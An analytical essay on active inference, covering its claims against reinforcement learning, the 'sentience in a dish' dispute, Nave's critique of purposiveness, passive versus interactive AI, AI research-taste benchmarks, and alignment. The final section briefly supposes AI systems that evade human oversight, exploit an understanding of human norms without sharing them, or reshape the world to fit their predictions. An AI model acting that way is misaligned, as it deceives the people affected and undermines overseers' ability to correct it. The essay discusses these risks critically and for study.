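Friston and colleagues say they show that "neither sentient nor intentional behaviour can be explained by reinforcement learning." They did not test a reinforcement learner on any of the tasks, so this conclusion depends on their arguments.

*Active Inference and Intentional Behavior* argues that nobody can reward a culture of neurons because nobody knows what it finds rewarding, whereas the free energy principle implies that it will find unpredictability aversive. But a reinforcement learning theorist can adopt the same hypothesis and treat predictable input as the reward. The experimenters also chose which events would produce noise, much as a trainer chooses which behaviour to punish. The preprint's abstract says that such networks learn "in the absence of reward or reinforcement", but the abstract of the version published in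 *Neural Computation* in 2025 omits that phrase.

Intentional behaviour contrasts mainly with model-free methods such as Q-learning, which do not predict what will follow an action. Model-based reinforcement learning does make such predictions, and Friston and colleagues themselves cite MuZero, a 2019 DeepMind system that learned models of Atari games, Go, chess and shogi and used them to plan. They still object that reinforcement learning defines a goal through a reward function, while inductive planning defines it as a hidden state.

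In the building with the roof, that difference has no effect on behaviour. Suppose a reinforcement learner receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the roof. The best total it can expect is −1 from the stairs, −2 from the corridor, −3 from the hall and −4 from the storeroom. It therefore goes from the hall to the corridor, as the inductive planner does. The same values can be calculated by backward induction, which Da Costa and colleagues trace to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who used it in 1913 to prove that chess has optimal strategies. They also show that reward-optimal plans must satisfy backward induction. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent receives a target state as an input, so one trained agent can pursue many different goals.

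Inductive planning combines a distant goal with curiosity and preferences in a single score, and it excludes unhelpful moves very quickly. These are good reasons to use it, but reinforcement learning can produce the same kind of behaviour.

### The dispute over "sentient"

Kagan and colleagues put "sentience" in their title, using "sentient" to mean "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Thirty researchers objected in a letter to the same journal, *A response to claims of emergent intelligence and sentience in a dish* (Balci, Ben Hamed and colleagues, 2023). They called the widespread negative reaction among scientists legitimate and questioned the central claim that a single layer of neurons can display intelligent and sentient behaviour. An expert comment from the Science Media Centre (2022) had already described the results as interesting and important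 but "simple" circuit responses.

In *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience*, Kagan, Razi and colleagues (2023) replied that they had meant the word in a deflationary, technical sense, as with "surprise" in work on the free energy principle. They recommended that future papers include glossaries and agreed that misunderstandings should not fuel ethical debates.

The comparison with "surprise" is not very reassuring. It matters little if a reader mistakes a log probability for a feeling, but many people regard sentience, in the sense of a capacity to feel, as a reason for moral concern. The technical meaning of "sentience" also changed, from responsiveness and adaptive internal processes in 2022 to planning based on predicted consequences in 2023. The later definition is clearer, but the cultures had not been tested for planning.

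Parr has used the word in a similar way, though he was not an author of the experiment or the reply. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston present active inference as a theory of "(basic) sentience", in which sentient behaviour depends on the brain's internal models. The theory may help to explain how a creature perceives and acts, but it does not explain why perceiving or acting should feel like anything.

### Whose goal is it?

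Even if an agent plans its way to an intended state, the goal may matter only to the people who built the agent. Kathryn Nave, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argues that minimising free energy does not capture what makes organisms purposive. According to Penguin Random House's summary of her book *A Drive to Survive* (2025), the free energy principle turns the drive for self-preservation into a requirement to keep showing the same "most likely" pattern of activity. Any stable inanimate system also meets that requirement.

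A pendulum, for example, returns to rest after a push. Someone could say that the pendulum predicts rest and corrects an error by returning to it, but this would not give the pendulum a purpose. In the doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, Nave (2022) concludes that defenders of the principle must either treat talk of intentions as merely a useful way to describe systems or attribute intentions to pendulums as well as people.

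Nave compares organisms with the control centre of Britain's electricity grid, which forecasts demand and adjusts supply to keep the voltage constant. The centre runs on electricity, so in a weak sense it depends on its own success. But if the power fails, its transistors and wires remain intact, and it can resume when the power returns. A cell's enzymes and membrane, by contrast, make its metabolism possible and fall apart if that metabolism stops. Nave explains this difference using a theory called closure of constraints, in which the structures that direct an organism's flow of energy exist only because that flow keeps rebuilding them. Nave argues that only such a system has its own existence as a goal.

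Parr and his co-authors' best reply would be that the free energy principle was never meant to separate agents from pendulums, but that particular generative models can. A pendulum does not compare possible futures, whereas an intentional agent can give up something it would prefer now to reach a later state. This answers the pendulum example but not the control centre one. The centre forecasts and plans, so it could count as "sentient". Given an intended state and a backward search, it could also count as intentional.

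Another possible reply is that an organism's preferences reflect what its metabolism requires. Pezzulo and colleagues describe creatures as seeking evidence of their own continued existence, such as a normal body temperature. This plausibly explains where an animal's goals come from. However, a modeller could give the same preference to a simulated agent that has no metabolism. The simulated Pong player, similarly, continues to exist however often it misses the ball.

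Whether this gap matters depends on what one wants to know. To predict whether a system will work around obstacles, an engineer needs to know its model, its intended states and how it plans, but not whether its parts rebuild themselves. Nave, though, is asking whether the goal is the system's own. The contrast between a cell and a control centre illustrates a real difference, but a critic can still ask why a system would need fragile, self-renewing parts to have purposes. Nave expects some people to remain unconvinced, including those who want to reduce subjectivity to atoms.

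Nave's objection to active inference is also limited. In a podcast interview, Brain Inspired's *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave says that organisms must keep some things stable to change others, and that active inference is a useful way to connect this control with higher-level inference. But Nave rejects the idea that it provides the foundation for a theory of cognition. Parr's models of eye movements and planning do not depend on that idea, and they could be right even if minimising free energy is not what makes something alive.

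## What the theory implies for artificial agents

Nave doubts that an artificial agent's goals could be its own. Parr and his co-authors have raised a related doubt about whether generative AI understands anything. In *Generating meaning* (2024), Pezzulo, Parr, the neuroscientist Paul Cisek, the philosopher Andy Clark and Friston compare living organisms with systems such as large language models, which learn to predict text. Both have generative models, but organisms learn theirs by acting on the world, while generative AI, which the paper calls "passive AI", learns from fixed data.

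### The case against passive AI

An organism has to act to stay alive, so its model must predict and control the sensory results of its movements. Each movement also tests the model, because the world may not respond as predicted. *Generating meaning* argues that this constant testing is essential to genuine understanding. It also gives organisms a sense that things matter, since some outcomes are good for them and others are bad. Pezzulo and colleagues suggest that future AI might learn affordances, the actions that objects and places make possible, by engaging with the world through a body, either before passive training or instead of it.

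Acting can help an agent distinguish between causal explanations that fit the same observations. Suppose a warning light and a siren always come on together. The light may trigger the siren, the siren may trigger the light, or a smoke detector may trigger both. Someone who only watches cannot tell which, however long they watch. Someone who switches the light on by hand and hears nothing has ruled out that the light triggers the siren.

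A person can learn the result of an electrical test by reading an electrician's report instead of running the test. Similarly, text records the results of a vast number of experiments, so a system that learns from text can learn about causes without intervening itself, though it cannot learn the result of a test that nobody has tried.

In *Shared worlds, shared minds*, Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) ask whether a book about carpentry would enable an AI to know how to make a chair. They accept that a large and varied enough dataset might cover every contingency that matters, which would make agency unnecessary. Still, they think learning only from human data may limit a system to what people know and express. They also suspect that robots trained this way would cope badly with noise and ambiguity, so people might have to redesign homes, factories and roads to suit them. This position is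 more cautious than the 2024 article's because it leaves open whether a system must act to learn a good model.

### How passive is current AI?

An early reply came from Jan Kulveit, who leads an AI alignment research group at Charles University in Prague. In *Predictive Minds* (2023), Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov argue that passivity is a matter of degree. A language model's outputs are already actions, since people publish them, carry out the plans they contain and feed them into other software. Some of the results end up in later models' training text.

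According to Kulveit and colleagues, language models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. Web search and training on human feedback closed the loop only slightly, because what a model did after its release did not feed back into its training. They expected developers to close it for commercial reasons, and predicted that models would then become more aware of themselves. In their thought experiment, a person sees the world only through dozens of security cameras and has to work out which figure on the screens is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but it would work better to wave a hand and see which figure waves.

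The label "passive" fits the leading systems of late 2026 much less well. Developers also train them with reinforcement learning, so the models learn from the results of their own attempts. They use tools too, and so observe the effects of their actions while they work on a task. The slowest part of the loop is still the one Kulveit and colleagues identified. Information a model gains while working for a user usually stays in its notes or its context, the text it is processing, until developers train a successor.

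*Shared worlds, shared minds* explicitly extends interactive learning to systems without bodies, such as a digital sports coach that learns from athletes' results which advice works. This weakens one possible defence of *Generating meaning*, that using software tools is not the same as having a body. If the coach learns by acting, so does a coding agent that runs a program, reads the error and tries again. The remaining difference is that the coach and the coding agent have nothing at stake. *The Missing Reward* (2025) moves the objection from bodies toward stakes by arguing that even AI trained on its own experience cannot form its own objectives.

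### Curiosity in people and machines

Active inference also includes a claim about how agents gather information, which is easier to test than a claim about understanding. In *Your brain does not perceive reality, it predicts it*, a 2026 article for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Parr writes that each eye movement a reader makes selects the visual data that best resolve uncertainty about what comes next. He illustrates the link between action and perception with Troxler fading, in which the colours around a cross fade if you stare at it without moving your eyes, and return when your eyes move. This shows that seeing depends on eye movement, but not that the eyes move to reduce uncertainty, since neurons that adapt to an unchanging image would also explain the fading. The editors' introduction credits Parr with the view that curiosity is as fundamental to behaviour as reward, which would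 fit the role of information gain in expected free energy.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose what to find out. On eight open-ended problems in AI research, a model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran them on a single AI chip for up to 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt at each problem served as the baseline. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for a human.

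Choosing experiments well requires knowing which results are still uncertain. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that a researcher who can predict a result does not need to run the experiment. They asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from the descriptions and earlier results. The models closed about half the gap between a forecast that repeats the previous score and the estimated limit set by random noise.

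The efficiency figure doesn't directly measure curiosity, though, because a model that already knew a good recipe from published papers would need few experiments and look efficient without seeking much information. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature, and the human experts' submissions had none either. The experts were better at judging whether a result was significant. The strongest first measured how much scores varied between runs, then ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that. In active inference terms, they estimated the precision of their feedback before relying on it. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed.

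Models have more trouble when nobody gives them a target. For *rTaste* (2026), Art Kanke gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. The models proposed 415 small experiments and ranked their own proposals before a separate agent ran them. Their top choices were more likely than random picks to be the experiments that AI auditors later valued most. But Kanke found no evidence that these choices were better than the experiments the models had written first.

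There is therefore good evidence that agents seek information efficiently when someone else has defined success, but only weak evidence that they do so when they have to decide what is worth knowing. Neither study shows that the models minimise expected free energy, because training them to get high scores could produce the same choices. TasteVal is, however, evidence against the idea that a system trained largely on human text cannot learn from its own experiments.

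### Does acting well require understanding?

If understanding means predicting the effects of an intervention and changing one's plans when the prediction fails, Opus 5.5 showed a good deal of it on TasteVal. The word can also mean that the outcome has to matter to the system, and no score could settle whether it does. The account in *Generating meaning* requires both, since it ties understanding to testing a model and to staying alive. The success of current AI makes it harder to maintain that a system can predict and revise its plans only if the outcome matters to it.

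An active inference program would not automatically have understanding in the second sense. *The Problem of Meaning* (2022) argues that the drive to minimise expected free energy could serve as an artificial agent's own norm, so that information would mean something to the agent as well as to its users. It also raises the objection that a program might model autonomy without having any, just as a model of intelligence may lack intelligence. Perhaps an agent would need a material body of the right kind. If so, there is as much reason to doubt that Parr's simulated agents understand as there is to doubt that a language model does.

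Parr and his co-authors' 2023 definition of intentional behaviour raises another difficulty when applied to large neural networks. It requires an intended hidden state within the agent's model. In their simulations, anyone can look up the states because the modellers list them in tables. Nobody has written such a list for a large neural network. If nobody can explain how the network works, nobody can identify its intended state, so its behaviour does not count as intentional under this definition.

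This seems to be a limit on what observers can know, and a poor reason to deny that the network has intentions. If researchers later found a representation of a goal inside the network, and a process that ruled out actions leading away from that goal, the network would meet the definition even though nothing in it had changed. Kulveit and colleagues cite evidence that language models form internal models of the world, so researchers may be able to apply the definition to some of them.

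### Agents that build their own models

Parr has also helped develop an alternative to large neural networks. *From pixels to planning* describes a program that builds the structure of its own generative model. The program divides each image into small blocks and records the distinct patterns in each block. It then groups neighbouring blocks, records the distinct combinations, and repeats this until a single state represents the whole image. For video, it also groups successive moments, so the higher states represent longer events. It uses inductive planning to play games.

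| Task | What the program learned from | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 130 images to build the model, then about 2,000 that it selected from 10,000 | 95.1% of 1,000 new images correct |
| Simplified Pong | 1,024 frames selected from 21,280 frames of random play | No misses in the simulation shown |
| Simplified Breakout | 2,048 selected frames of random play | Occasional misses, followed by recovery |

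The program learned Pong in about 18 seconds on a personal computer. It was 99.8% accurate on the half of the digits that best fitted its model, so the fit was a useful guide to whether a classification was correct. These are small problems, however. The Pong screen had only 12 × 9 positions, and convolutional neural networks were more than 99% accurate on the same set of digits in the 1990s, although they learned from more images. *From pixels to planning* calls it "self-evident" that its methods generally need less data than existing machine learning, but it deliberately reports no benchmark comparisons.

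Nine of the ten authors, all but Parr, list an affiliation with VERSES, a company that develops AI based on active inference. The paper declares no conflict of interest. These affiliations do not make the results wrong, but independent comparisons would be more valuable than further demonstrations.

The program is also a strange example of learning by acting, because it built its model of Pong from a fixed set of frames, after a filter had removed every sequence that included a miss. It played for itself only afterwards, for 512 more frames, and this mainly made it more confident. Developers train language models in the same order, with passive learning first and action later.

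The program also doesn't represent its own actions. It predicts a future in which the ball gets hit, and a separate process moves the paddle to fulfil the prediction. According to *Shared worlds, shared minds*, agency depends on a model of oneself, including the ability to distinguish the effects of one's own actions from other events. By that standard, the program has less agency than one might infer from its Pong score.

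### The problem of relevance

*What active inference still can't do* objects that the theory does not explain how an agent works out what is relevant. *From pixels to planning* is a concrete case, because its modellers decided what was relevant in advance. They grouped pixels with their neighbours and kept only the frames that led from one hit to the next. The paper acknowledges that the resulting models are brittle and will not recognise new events. It compares them to someone who can ride a bicycle from a familiar starting position but not after falling off.

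An agent that seeks information gain attends to whatever would reduce its uncertainty, but it can be uncertain only about things its model includes. The agent that chose the lit place to look at a switch could do so only because its modeller had included a switch in its model. Structure learning could add new hidden states, but the agent would still need a way to decide which of the world's countless regularities to represent.

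Language models handle part of this problem in practice. For four of the TasteVal problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the data that models normally use to check their progress. Claude Opus 5.0 nearly always built its own tests, often from public datasets that matched its guess about the hidden data. Its efficiency relative to the experts, who had known the scoring rule, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with only four problems the drop was not statistically significant. Opus 5.0 could evidently make reasonable guesses about what mattered, although nobody had listed the relevant states for it. A theory of agency should explain how it did so, which this result does not.

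### Sharing beliefs with other agents

An agent can learn what matters from others. In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulate three agents that each see a different part of the same scene and broadcast their beliefs about it, like birds watching for predators. In a further simulation, a newcomer learns the others' language through exposure to the same sights and signals. In the last, three agents without a language develop one. In each case, the agents minimise free energy, which favours signals that make the world more predictable. The paper's listed affiliations again include VERSES.

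The benefit of sharing follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose the probability of a predator is 0.1, and three birds each see a movement that is three times as likely if a predator is there. Each bird alone should raise the probability to 0.25. If the three movements are independent evidence, the birds together should raise it to 0.75. But if all three saw the same branch move, 0.25 is still correct, and birds that treated their reports as independent would frighten one another needlessly. A group of agents therefore needs to keep track of where its beliefs came from.

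The simulations also depend on common ground. Friston and colleagues explain that agents can share beliefs only if one agent's beliefs correspond to the other's, and they give their agents models with some of the same structure. People and AI systems do not start with this shared structure.

### Alignment and oversight

*Shared worlds, shared minds* proposes that AI systems could develop common ground with people by learning alongside them. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston compare this with football, where a player learns to pass among teammates who are ready to receive the ball. They suggest that AI trained partly through ongoing interaction with people might develop representations that fit human norms from the start. They call the approach largely unexplored, accept that it might give up some superhuman abilities, and warn that fluent conversation can create an illusion of shared understanding.

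Parr and his co-authors are more worried about systems that learn through autonomous interaction. People would have fewer opportunities to oversee such systems, which might devise strategies that nobody can understand. The researchers therefore want designers to address alignment early.

Parr has made no known statement on his own about AI risk, alignment or governance. He gave two long podcast interviews in 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk's *Dr. Thomas Parr* and Invisible Machines' *How do human brains inform "thinking" machines*, but none of the titles on his own list of interviews and talks refers to AI safety.

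A weakness of the proposal to train AI among people is that an AI could learn an accurate model of human norms without acquiring a preference for following them. Active inference itself allows for this, because a generative model separates an agent's beliefs about how the world works from its prior preferences. A fraudster, for example, may share a victim's understanding of money, promises and trust, and use it to steal.

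In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit describes how the theory fills this gap for animals. Without something extra, an active inference system would explore a little and then try to make its surroundings more predictable. Evolution fixes a few expectations, such as a normal body temperature. From these a person learns others, such as wearing a jacket in cold weather, which then work as goals.

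An AI system has no such inheritance, so its designers have to supply the equivalent. If they let it learn its preferences instead, it may learn bad ones, as some of the FrozenLake agents did when they came to prefer the hole. Kulveit and colleagues warn that language models might similarly learn to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone intending it. Reinforcement training gives developers more influence over what a model tries to bring about, but they still have to choose the right rewards and check what the model has learned from them.
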